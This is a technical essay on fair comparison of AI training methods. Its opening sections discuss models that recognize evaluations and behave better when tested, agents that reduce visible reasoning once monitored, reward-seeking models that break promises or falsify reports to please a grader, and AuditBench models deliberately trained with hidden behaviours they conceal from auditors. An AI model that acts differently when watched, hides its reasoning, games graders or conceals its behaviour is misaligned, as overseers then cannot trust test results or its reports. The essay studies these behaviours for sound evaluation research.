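Awareness distorts a comparison only when behavior depends on it. Suppose a model recognizes a share $r$ of the test runs as tests, misbehaves at rate $b_1$ in those runs and at rate $b_0$ in the others. The test then reports

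$$r\,b_1 + (1-r)\,b_0.$$

Suppose an SFT model and an RLHF model both misbehave in 5% of the test runs they recognize as tests ($b_1$) and 30% of those they don't ($b_0$). If the SFT model recognizes 20% of the runs and the RLHF model recognizes 80%, their measured misbehavior rates are 25% and 10%. RLHF seems to have removed more than half of the misbehavior, but both models would misbehave 30% of the time in real use if they never mistook it for a test.

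The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-deployment test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon stated in some of its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. The news report also describes an OpenAI test in which agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored.

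A rate of 96% doesn't mean that the test changed the model's behavior in 96% of runs. In Anthropic's safety report, which cheema quotes, readings of Mythos 5.2's internal activity connected awareness of the test to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The figures for three earlier models were 36% (Opus 5.5), 35% (Mythos 5.1) and 32% (Opus 5). cheema objects that even these numbers don't show whether awareness made the behavior better or worse, or by how much.

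*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that put two Anthropic models in an environment that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut. In half the runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment belonged to "a benchmark that measures agent behaviour".

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% took the shortcut | 53% |
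| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

One sentence doubled the difference between the models, from 23 points to 46. Fable 5.2 comes out ahead either way, but the same effect could have reversed the order if the starting difference had been smaller. The result comes from a single environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it tentative. Fable 5.2 still cheated on another task, whose grading had an unplanned flaw.

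*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared agents' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six models studied did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about what the test measured. The researchers then changed the prompt. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose or a false one changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

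The two findings may be compatible. The sentence in peralice's experiment announced a test and also mentioned that the benchmark measures behavior, which hints at the purpose. The studies also used different tasks, and the models may differ. If models' behavior in a test depends on their guess about its purpose, a training method that makes them better at guessing would improve their safety scores, even if it didn't change how they act in real use.

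Test awareness therefore makes good behavior in a test weaker evidence. In an earlier round of tests, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI couldn't rule out that the models had behaved differently because they recognized the evaluation. Bad behavior in a test is harder to dismiss. Mythos 5 often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated, so Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of a failure even when the model believes that nothing is real. A failure in a test shows that the model will behave this way under some conditions, but given Hsu and Arnesen's results, it may do so less often in use than in the test.

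Randomly assigning prompts to different conditions accounts for test awareness better than sorting runs by whether the model mentioned a test. Runs in which the model mentions one may involve more artificial tasks, and some models recognize a test without writing that down. In the randomized design, models from every training method are tested with no mention of a test, with a plain statement that it is a test, and with a statement of the test's purpose. If the methods rank in the same order in all three conditions, differences in awareness are unlikely to have produced that order.

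### A probe for comparing checkpoints of one run

A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested is especially a problem when testing for reward-seeking, the tendency to do what the grader rewards instead of what users or developers want. During training, the grader usually rewards what users and developers want, so both motives produce the same behavior. Telling the model in a prompt that the grader rewards something else would separate the two motives, but a capable model may recognize the prompt as a test.

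Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, instead change what the model believes through extra training. They generate thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, in which a grader prefers one thing and another party prefers the opposite. One copy of the model trains on these documents, and a second copy trains on a matching set with the preferences swapped. Neither set describes how AI models behave, because a model could imitate such a description. The researchers then compare what the two copies do on test prompts that don't mention the preferences.

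Most of the tests use harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be how often a model uses style $f$ after reading that the grader $G$ wants $f$ and the developer $D$ wants the alternative. The measure is

$$\Delta_f = \text{logit}\,R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{logit}\,R(G_{\neg f}, D_f), \qquad \text{logit}\,R = \log\frac{R}{1-R}.$$

A positive value means that the model agrees with the grader. Log-odds keep the measure usable when a model almost always chooses one style, since a rate of 98% can rise by only two percentage points.

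The second party is necessary. In early experiments with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style and inferred that the leadership wanted it too. Similarly, a model could shift toward the grader's preference because it assumes users share it. Making the grader's and users' preferences conflict directly rules out this explanation.

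To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party for all three. When the version trained to please the grader read that the grader and users disagreed about a style, swapping their preferences changed its choice by 81 percentage points. On three other coding tests, the version trained to please users had a negative score, meaning it leaned slightly toward the grader. That score may be accurate, because the original model already leaned that way and the training to please users had worked least well of the three. A score near zero is therefore hard to interpret without the starting model's score.

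Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favor of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, while the gaps between users, leadership and European law changed much less. The growth in the grader's gap was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

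They also used the method to test honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise. The log-odds gaps are calculated from the percentages.

| Checkpoint | After reading that the grader rewards finishing the task | After reading that the grader rewards honesty | Difference | Log-odds gap |
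|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to the rate before any documents, so the documents describing a grader that rewards finishing didn't make the model more dishonest. The large difference came from the other set of documents, which made the model mostly keep its promises. At the early checkpoint both sets lowered the rate, probably because so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent. Comparing the two copies with each other, rather than with the original model, cancels much of this side effect. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, also had a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

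This design controls for far more than a comparison of finished models from different developers. All checkpoints come from the same run and share their pretraining, and each is given the same documents and tests. The main difference is the length of reinforcement learning. A later checkpoint might also absorb the documents better, or recall them more often because it reasons for longer. The researchers examined these and other explanations and found that none accounted for the change. The small changes between other parties support this finding, although better absorption would hardly show up there if the model was indifferent to both parties.

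The same probe also gave higher scores after a different kind of training, in which two models learned to cheat on coding tests. The average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 points in the unmodified gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The size of the shift depended heavily on the model, so a score from one model family isn't a standard for another.

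These results don't show how RLHF, DPO and SFT rank against each other. The o3 result concerns longer and shorter training with grader rewards, and it holds only for the study's coding and honesty tasks. A tester could apply the probe to models from all four methods, but the probe involves fine-tuning on about 20 million tokens of documents, and a DPO model might absorb these less thoroughly than an SFT model. The tester would therefore have to ask every model about the documents' claims and confirm that the claims come up equally often during the tasks. Højmark and colleagues found that recall was low in some environments even with one method.

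### What AuditBench compares

In the tests so far, the tester has known which trait to look for, but an auditor doesn't and may miss a behavior because training made it rare, subtle or hard to get the model to disclose. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with known hidden behaviors to test which auditing tools find them. The behaviors range from constant flattery to a subtle preference for one country's interests.

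Each of the 14 behaviors appears in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The researchers first used SFT to train the behaviors into the models. They trained half the models on 3,000 chat transcripts that showed the behavior and 3,000 ordinary conversations, and the other half on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which a model with the same name had behaved that way. They then trained every model not to disclose its behavior, half of them with SFT and half with KTO, which learns from single answers labeled desirable or undesirable. All 56 models still showed their behavior more than the original Llama did.

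The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A run succeeded if an AI classifier judged at least one guess correct. The auditor had ordinary chat in all 13 setups and one extra tool in 12 of them. Each setup ran 16 times on each model, so every overall percentage below comes from 896 runs.

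| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success over all models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without the chat formatting. User sampling has the model write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of the model's reply. When a tool has a helper, a second AI model writes many varied inputs and the agent receives all the results. Without a helper, the agent often used the tool poorly. It never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it, so a low score for a tool can reflect the agent's choices more than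 the tool's potential.

Success depended strongly on how the models had been trained. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents and then with SFT, and 22.2% for models trained on transcripts and then with KTO. On models trained on documents, text completion with a helper found the behavior in 86.6% of runs after SFT and 82.6% after KTO. It helped much less on models trained on transcripts, and hardly at all after KTO.

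A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behavior tends to produce similar text when it continues a document. An audit that uses text completion therefore partly measures the format of the training data. Two models trained with the same SFT loss could flatter users equally often and still get very different audit results because one learned from documents and the other from conversations.

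Five of the tools read or change the model's internal activations. The table shows how their average success compared with chat alone.

| Behavior learned from | SFT stage | KTO stage |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 6.7 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Transcripts | within 1 point | 3.8 points lower |

Judging by these results alone, a tester would recommend the tools after trying them on the first group but advise against them after trying them on the last. However, the evidence for harm is weak. Each group has 14 models, which gives 224 runs per setup. If the runs are independent, each of these differences has a standard error of about 3 to 4 points, and a drop of that size could easily be chance.

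The most striking result needs the same caution. On the hardest group, 9 of the 12 tools scored below chat alone, and the best beat it by only 2.1 points. All 12 comparisons use the same score for chat alone, so if that score was a few points too high by luck, most tools would appear harmful. Still, no tool gave a worthwhile gain on these models. Honesty steering was more clearly harmful, because its overall deficit of 13.2 points is about six standard errors. Steered models often admitted to problems they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads.

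The gap between the SFT and KTO models doesn't show that KTO itself makes models harder to audit, because other differences could contribute to it. The two groups differ in data as well as loss, since only the KTO models learned from negative examples. KTO also ran at half the learning rate of SFT. Finally, Sheshadri and colleagues had adjusted their tools on 12 of the models, all from the SFT stage, which could give the tools an advantage on models of that kind.

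The type of conversation also affected the results. Chat alone revealed a habit of deferring to users, a form of sycophancy, in 17 of 64 runs, while an agent with Petri's summaries found it in 41. But for a model that withholds information to protect animals, chat alone succeeded in 60 runs and the agent with summaries in 37. Petri's conversations run over several turns and mostly involve high-stakes opportunities for sabotage. Depending on which setup they used, a tester who relied on only one could call the same model mainly sycophantic or mainly protective of animals.

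An audit score is a poor measure of how much of a bad trait a training method leaves behind, because it combines the strength of the behavior, how readily the model reveals it, and how well the tool suits the training data. To compare methods, a tester could first measure how often each model shows the known behavior in matched scenarios, then compare audit success only among models with similar rates. AuditBench includes the first measurement, scored on 50 scenarios per model. All its models are narrow fine-tunes of one Llama model. Such training tends to leave traces that are easy to read, so behaviors that arise from ordinary preference training may be harder to find.

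### Using one internal probe on several models

Internal probes might seem to avoid these problems because they don't depend on what a model chooses to write. A linear probe reads a property from the model's activations $h$ with

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b,$$

where a tester fits the direction $w$ and offset $b$ to labeled examples, such as true and false statements. A positive score counts as "true". The open question is whether a probe fitted to one checkpoint means the same thing on another.

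Suppose in the starting model, true statements score 2 on average and false ones −2, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Fine-tuning may shift all the scores or rotate the direction that separates the two groups.

| Change from fine-tuning | Old probe: accuracy | Old probe: AUROC | New probe: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 99.8% | 98% |
| All scores rise by 3 | 58% | 99.8% | 98% |
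| Direction turns by 60° | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| Direction turns by 90° | 50% | 50% | 98% |

The fine-tuned model separates true from false statements equally well in every row. If DPO rotated the direction by 60° and SFT left it unchanged, the old probe would score lower on the DPO model, and a reader might wrongly conclude that DPO had made the model worse at this. Reporting AUROC alongside accuracy reveals a simple shift in scores, because the shift can change accuracy but not AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

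Fitting a new probe to each model avoids marking a model down just because the direction the old probe uses has rotated. But the new probe may pick up something else that happens to match the labels, such as the topic or length of the statements. A tester should therefore try both the old and new probes on several sets of statements. If the old probe works on every model, the comparison is fairly safe. If only the new probes work, the models probably represent the information differently, and the sizes of their scores aren't comparable.

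AuditBench includes a limited test of whether a tool trained for one model works on fine-tuned versions of it. Sheshadri and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features that people can interpret, to fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The company Goodfire had trained the autoencoders for the original model. They gave little overall benefit in any of the four groups of fine-tuned models. But in the easiest group, they raised detection of a hidden bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, by pointing to features about regulation and government. So at least some features kept a useful meaning after fine-tuning. The weak overall result doesn't show that the other features lost their meaning, because the auditing agent often failed to use good evidence. For example, it missed that one model cheated on programming problems, even though the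 features pointed to programming test formats.

Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that linear probes on Claude Fable 5's activations could distinguish environments that were easy to exploit from those that weren't, and that the distinction grew during training. This growth could mean that the model attended more to exploitable environments, or only that it represented the same information more strongly. Anthropic also steered the activations against the model's representation of the grader. This changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training, so the representation had a causal effect on behavior.

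Steering gives better evidence of a direction's role than a probe's accuracy does, but its strength also has to be comparable between models. Adding a vector of length 5 is a large push if a model's activations typically vary by 2 along that direction, but a small one if they vary by 20. A tester comparing SFT, DPO and RLHF versions should scale the vector to each model's own variation, try several strengths, and include random vectors of the same length. Otherwise a model can seem to depend more on a direction only because it received a stronger push. The false confessions under honesty steering show that testers also have to check whether the steered answers are true, even when they change as expected.

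## Differences between pipelines that are not the objective

A test can measure the gap between two models correctly while a reader credits the gap to the wrong cause. Suppose developers train one model with SFT on a weak model's answers and another with DPO on a strong model's answers. If $S$ is a pipeline's average score, the gap splits into two parts:

$$S(\text{DPO, strong}) - S(\text{SFT, weak}) = \big[S(\text{DPO, strong}) - S(\text{SFT, strong})\big] + \big[S(\text{SFT, strong}) - S(\text{SFT, weak})\big].$$

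If an RLAIF model learns from the feedback of a stronger model than the one that wrote the SFT model's training answers, the difference between their scores combines the effect of the objective with the effect of the stronger model. The two scores aren't enough to separate these effects, however good the test. Separating them requires a third model, trained with SFT on the stronger model's answers.

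Many published comparisons lack such controls. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025), in *RainbowPO*, note that papers on DPO variants use different base models, training data, setups and metrics, while each claims to outperform DPO.

### Who wrote the example answers

Around 2023, developers of open models often ran SFT on ShareGPT, a set of chatbot conversations with answers from GPT-3.5, and then trained on preferences from GPT-4. The second stage helped a lot, but some of the gain may have come from switching to a better model, since these pipelines used GPT-4 only in that stage. People credited the gain to AI feedback.

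*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, by Sharma, Keh and colleagues, controlled for differences in prompts by using the same ShareGPT prompts for every model. One pipeline ran SFT on a teacher model's answers to all the prompts. The other ran SFT on 10% of them and used the rest for AI feedback. For each remaining prompt, GPT-4 or Claude chose between the teacher's answer and one from the SFT model, and DPO trained the model on these choices. (The first version of the paper called this RLAIF, and the NeurIPS version calls it "learning from AI feedback".) Using 10% for SFT was enough because more SFT data barely improved Llama 7B. Pairs that included a teacher's answer also gave better models than pairs from the SFT model alone, so the setup favored AI feedback.

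With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, AI feedback raised AlpacaEval win rates by more than 10 points over SFT for almost every base model, though Llama 7B with GPT-4 feedback gained much less. But SFT on the critic's answers matched or beat the feedback pipeline for every base model. When GPT-4 was the teacher in both pipelines, feedback added little or nothing. Sharma and colleagues conclude that AI feedback mostly made up for a weak teacher.

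GPT-4 was both the critic and the judge, with the same prompt wording in both roles. Sharma and colleagues expected this to help the feedback models, since DPO had trained them to satisfy that judge, so they found SFT's success more surprising. However, GPT-4 had also written the answers used to train the winning SFT models, and SFT on a judge's answers causes more leakage than DPO on its labels, as the section on judges described. GPT-4 may therefore have favored the SFT models, and an unrelated judge could rank the feedback models above them.

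The finding that feedback adds little after training on GPT-4's answers is more reliable. Both models had trained on such answers, so much of that bias should cancel out, although the SFT model trained on ten times as many. Any extra bias from the labels would have favored the feedback model. Neither comparison corrects for answer length.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible cause with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. SFT on 500,000 teacher answers earns more reward than preference training on 500,000 pairs of student answers, because the pairs contain hardly any good answers to reinforce. This doesn't explain why DPO added little when GPT-4 was the teacher, since one answer in every pair came from GPT-4.

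The paper also warns against applying its conclusion to human feedback. People may recognize better answers than they write, especially when they have to write thousands. The same annotators can therefore provide weak demonstrations for SFT but good preference judgments, which leaves RLHF more room to improve on SFT.

A tester can have one model write the SFT answers for every pipeline, so that differences in the quality of the examples don't determine the result. If the critic is stronger than that model, the tester also needs an SFT run on the critic's answers.

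### Base model and preference data

Sharma and colleagues also trained each of two base models with DPO twice, once on preference pairs that included its own answers and once on pairs that included the other model's. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval.

| | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

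Replacing Llama with Mistral adds 23.5 points in either column. Replacing the pairs adds 2.6 points in either row, which is about one standard error. Comparing a Mistral model trained with DPO to a Llama model trained with SFT would therefore mostly measure the difference between the base models. Every method should start from the same saved weights, since two versions of "Llama 7B" can differ too.

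Preference data mattered much more in a study with a wider choice of datasets. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) ran DPO on 14 datasets from one SFT model, Tulu 2 13B, and averaged 11 benchmarks by category. The SFT model scored 56.8. The DPO models ranged from 51.5 with votes from Chatbot Arena to 61.0 with UltraFeedback, so the dataset alone determined whether DPO appeared to help or harm. The Chatbot Arena model scored low mainly because its safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1.

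The way a dataset turns ratings into pairs can also matter. UltraFeedback has an overall rating of each answer and separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness. Choosing the preferred answers by the overall rating gave a score of 60.3, and choosing them by the average of the separate ratings gave 61.0. This 0.7-point difference is as large as the average gap Ivison and colleagues found between PPO and DPO.

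A newer study, *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), found smaller but still substantial differences when it changed only the dataset and kept DPO and all its training settings fixed. Across five datasets, a Llama model's average score ranged from 50.2 to 54.0 and a Qwen model's from 57.0 to 59.6. One dataset, which contains only code, raised Llama's average by 0.1 points and Qwen's by 1.6, so a result from one base model may not hold for another.

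Djuhera and colleagues also scored the pairs with a separate reward model. In four of the five datasets, its scores matched the recorded preference only 70% to 80% of the time. A training method that is less sensitive to doubtful labels could outperform another method on a noisy dataset but do worse than it on a clean one.

The fairest way to share data is to give every method the same preference pairs, with SFT training on only the preferred answers. A tester should then repeat the comparison on a second dataset.

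### Prompts

PPO needs preference labels only to train the reward model. After that, it can train on any prompt, labeled or not, whereas ordinary DPO can use only the prompts in its preference pairs. A team can therefore raise its model's math score by adding math prompts to the PPO run, without changing the objective.

Using a 70-billion-parameter reward model, Ivison and colleagues found that training on prompts from GSM8K raised accuracy on that benchmark from 46% to 62%, compared with 58% for a run on general prompts. But in a version based on Llama 3 8B, adding math and code prompts lowered the overall average from 65.8 to 58.9.

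To isolate the effect of the objective, a tester should restrict PPO to the prompts in the preference data. Someone choosing between complete pipelines has no reason to do this, because PPO's ability to use unlabeled prompts is a real advantage.

### An earlier SFT stage

DPO usually starts from an SFT model, but ORPO was designed to combine SFT and preference training in a single stage, so comparing the two as published changes both the loss and the number of stages. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, separated the effects of these two changes and also tested ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning), another single-stage method. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3.1 8B. SFT alone reached 6.7%.

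| | Single stage | Separate SFT stage, then preference loss |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 14.8% | 24.1% |
| ASFT | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| DPO | – | 23.4% |

ORPO trails DPO by 8.6 points in its published form but slightly leads it with a separate SFT stage. For the second column, however, Gorbatovski and colleagues both added that stage and removed the SFT term from the ORPO and ASFT losses. When they added the stage but kept the term, ORPO scored 13.4% and ASFT 11.4%, both below their single-stage results. The gain therefore came from separating SFT from preference training, not from an extra round of SFT.

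The original ORPO and ASFT losses also lack DPO's constant $\beta$. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one that multiplies each answer's score. In a second setup, with a different SFT dataset, tuning $\beta$ raised ORPO by 3.46 points and ASFT by 8.27 compared with the default of $\beta = 1$.

With these differences removed, they compared eight preference losses. The losses differ in how they score an answer $y$. Some use $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, as DPO does, and others use the log-odds of the answer, as ORPO does. They also differ in how they use the scores. If $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, typical forms are

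$$\text{pairwise: } -\log\sigma(\beta s_w - \beta s_l), \qquad \text{pointwise: } -\log\sigma(\beta s_w) - \log\sigma(-\beta s_l).$$

The pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the scores. With $\beta = 1$, it is 0.13 both for scores of 1 and −1 and for scores of 3 and 1. The pointwise loss rises from 0.63 for the first pair to 1.36 for the second, so a pointwise method can reduce its loss by lowering both scores equally, which changes neither their order nor the gap.

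For Llama 3.1 8B, the four pairwise methods won 19.0% to 21.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, and the four pointwise methods won 13.5% to 17.3%. The same separation appeared with Mistral 7B. If the pairwise/pointwise distinction had no effect, all four pairwise methods would beat all four pointwise methods one time in 70 ($p = 0.014$). The choice of score made no consistent difference. On an easy summarization task, and with a 3-billion-parameter model, the two groups were hard to tell apart.

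The grouping is imperfect because one of the "pointwise" losses, Cal-DPO, contains DPO's pairwise term as well as two pointwise ones. ORPO and ASFT are a better-matched pair because they use the same score, and ORPO, the pairwise method, also does better. The study covers only fixed preference pairs, so it doesn't show how either kind of loss compares with RLHF.

The amount of SFT before preference training can change how methods rank. Most methods reached at least 95% of their full-data score after SFT on 5% to 10% of the available data. With only 3%, ASFT did better than ORPO and SimPO, but both beat it when SFT data was plentiful.

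Xu and colleagues report a stronger example from a safety dataset. Starting from a general SFT model, DPO produced safe answers 55.4% of the time and PPO 99.5%. When they first ran SFT on safe answers from the dataset, DPO rose to 71.8% and PPO hardly changed. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe, and then pairs in which both were safe, brought DPO to 95.8%. The gap between the methods shrank from 44 points to about 4 while DPO's loss function stayed the same. But the last filter made answers much less helpful, because it removed the pairs that taught helpfulness.

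A tester can control for differences in the starting model by starting every preference method from the same saved SFT model. The SFT baseline should then get further training on the preferred answers. Otherwise the preference models will have trained for longer and on more data, which alone will make the baseline look worse.

### Fixed or fresh answers

PPO differs from ordinary DPO both in its loss and in training on fresh answers from the model. To test the effect of fresh answers, Xu and colleagues generated answers with the SFT model, labeled them with a reward model, ran DPO on them, and repeated the process with the resulting model. The safety rate was 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two. The second rate was about the same as PPO's, but the answers were still much less helpful than PPO's.

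Fresh answers didn't help DPO on programming problems. On the introductory problems of APPS, a coding benchmark, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% after SFT, 34.2% after DPO on its own answers, and 44.4% after PPO, with five attempts per problem. The labels came from running test cases, so poor labels can't explain DPO's result. PPO's advantage over SFT was smaller in smaller models, falling from 5.8 points at 34 billion parameters to 2.7 at 13 billion, and at 7 billion PPO scored 0.6 points lower.

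An evaluation can separate the effect of the training algorithm from that of the training data by including an online version of DPO, which uses PPO's reward model to label answers sampled from the model during training. Comparing online DPO with PPO tests the algorithm, and comparing it with ordinary DPO tests the combined effect of fresh answers and reward-model labels.

### Three comparisons of DPO and PPO

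Xu et al. and Ivison et al. both found that PPO outperformed ordinary DPO. For dialogue, Xu et al. trained both from Llama 2 7B on the same human preferences, and a GPT-4 judge preferred PPO's answer 42% of the time and DPO's 30%. PPO's lead over the version of DPO that used fresh answers was smaller, at 36% to 28%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a text on the mathematics of these methods, still cites the 42% to 30% result as evidence of DPO's drawbacks.

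Ivison and colleagues compared PPO with DPO on five datasets, using the same starting model, preference pairs and prompts for both. PPO had the higher average on all five, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, and the mean lead of 0.7 was statistically significant ($p < 0.05$). PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. It also scored 2.3 points higher on safety, but that lead came from the Chatbot Arena data, where DPO did badly, and PPO was 0.2 points worse on the other four datasets. PPO models were also more likely to reason step by step without being shown how, which may explain their lead on reasoning.

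*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion. It compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs, all from the same kind of 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Each algorithm got the same amount of tuning, with three values allowed for each of three settings. DPO, IPO, GRPO, REINFORCE (a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm) and best-of-$n$ cloning came out near the top, but PPO did not.

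Spangher and colleagues used an online version of DPO, which collects new preferences during training, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that PPO beats DPO on fixed pairs. Best-of-$n$ cloning trains the model to imitate its own best-of-$n$ answers, which is close to SFT on fresh answers. Its high rank suggests that SFT's usual weakness may lie partly in its data rather than its loss.

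PPO's settings may account for some of the remaining disagreement. Xu and colleagues found that batch size, the number of answers used for each update, had a large effect on PPO, and Spangher and colleagues didn't include it in PPO's sweep. Their judge was also inaccurate, agreeing with the correct preference only 70% of the time. If its errors were equally likely in both directions, a model that truly wins a share $w$ of comparisons would appear to win

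$$0.7w + 0.3(1-w) = 0.3 + 0.4w.$$

A true win rate of 60% would appear as 54%. With 200 prompts, the standard error is about 3.5 points, which is too large to reliably distinguish algorithms with similar win rates.

### Equal settings or equal tuning

Each method has its own best learning rate, batch size and $\beta$, so fixing these at the same values to make a comparison fair will still suit some methods better than others. One reason is that the same $\beta$ leads to different KL divergences even for closely related losses, as described in the section on reward and distance.

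The PPO experiments by Xu and colleagues show how much this can matter. The table gives their results on the introductory APPS problems. Each row adds one change to the row above.

| | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% |
| PPO, batch size 64 | 18.0% |
| Rescaled reward signals | 38.1% |
| Larger batches | 42.3% |
| Slowly updated reference model | 44.4% |

A team that stopped at the second row would have concluded that PPO makes a coding model much worse. The same three changes raised the average reward on dialogue only from 0.706 to 0.718, so settings that work on one task may not be safe to reuse on another.

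A poorly tuned baseline can also make a new idea look useful. SimPO's good results seemed to support the fixed margin in its loss. Zhao and colleagues added the same margin to DPO after finding DPO's best $\beta$, and performance fell steadily as the margin grew. They suggest that the margin helps SimPO because it partly replaces the reference model that SimPO lacks.

Researchers usually answer this objection by giving each method the same number of tuning runs and comparing the methods at their best settings. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for every method in their main comparison. They also checked the three best configurations of each method, so that the result wouldn't depend on a single lucky run.

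Sharma and colleagues tried three learning rates for SFT but only one learning rate and one $\beta$ for DPO. This favored SFT and is another reason for caution about its apparent tie with AI feedback. They also ran a small check with PPO, which gained at most 3.4 points over its SFT starting model, compared with 14.4 for DPO. They attribute the difference to their limited computing budget, which also led them to train PPO with LoRA, so the gap is not strong evidence for DPO over PPO.

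Equal numbers of trials still leave some advantages in place:

- A method with many important settings is harder to tune in a fixed number of runs. Three values for three settings can cover most of what matters in DPO but leave out PPO's batch size.
- The range of values can exclude the best one. In the study by Spangher and colleagues, the lowest learning rate tried was DPO's best on all three tasks, so an even lower one might have worked better.
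- Established methods have good defaults that earlier researchers paid to find. Ivison and colleagues searched for better DPO settings and ended up with previously published ones.

A method that gets more tuning runs can also score higher by chance. Suppose scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the settings make no real difference. The best of 3 runs will score about 0.8 points above average and the best of 27 about 2.0 points above, so the method with 27 runs would appear more than a point better. Testers can avoid this by choosing settings on validation questions, then training again with new random seeds and reporting only those runs on the test questions.

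### Compute and seeds

The same number of training runs can require very different amounts of computing. PPO generates answers during training and usually keeps several models in memory, so one run needs far more computing resources than a DPO run on the same pairs. Ivison and colleagues cut three large datasets to 60,908 pairs to make PPO training practical. They had already trained DPO on larger versions, which allows a further comparison.

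| Dataset | DPO, larger set | DPO, 60,908 pairs | PPO, 60,908 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (500,000 pairs) | 57.8 | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF (158,530 pairs) | 58.1 | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (180,099 pairs) | 59.2 | 58.4 | 58.7 |

PPO leads on all three datasets when both methods use the same pairs, but DPO with more data beats PPO trained on the smaller set each time. The order can therefore depend on whether the tester equalizes data or computing time. The table doesn't show that DPO is better, because PPO might also improve with more data. Reporting both comparisons, with the computing time for each run, lets readers use the one that matches their limits.

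Random seeds affect the order of the training data and the answers sampled during training. If the standard deviation between seeds is $s$ and each method has $n$ runs, the standard error of the difference between two methods is $s\sqrt{2/n}$. With $s = 1$ point, detecting a true gap of 0.7 points four times out of five would take about 32 runs per method. Few teams can do that many, so they need to look for larger effects or combine evidence from several datasets, as Ivison and colleagues did. With the same $s$ and five runs per method, as in Li's comparison of 20 DPO variants, a team could detect only gaps of about 2 points or more that reliably.

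### A factorial design

A factorial design varies several causes at once and tests every combination. Sharma and colleagues used one with two teachers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each tested with and without AI feedback. The design below separates the effects of the objective, the source of the answers and the source of the preference labels. The three models in each row learn from the same answer pairs and labels. The win rates are invented to show how to read the results.

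| Who wrote the answers | Who labeled them | SFT on preferred answers | DPO | RLHF with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | People | 40% | 48% | 49% |
| Weaker model | AI critic | 41% | 50% | 51% |
| Stronger model | People | 55% | 57% | 58% |
| Stronger model | AI critic | 55% | 57% | 59% |

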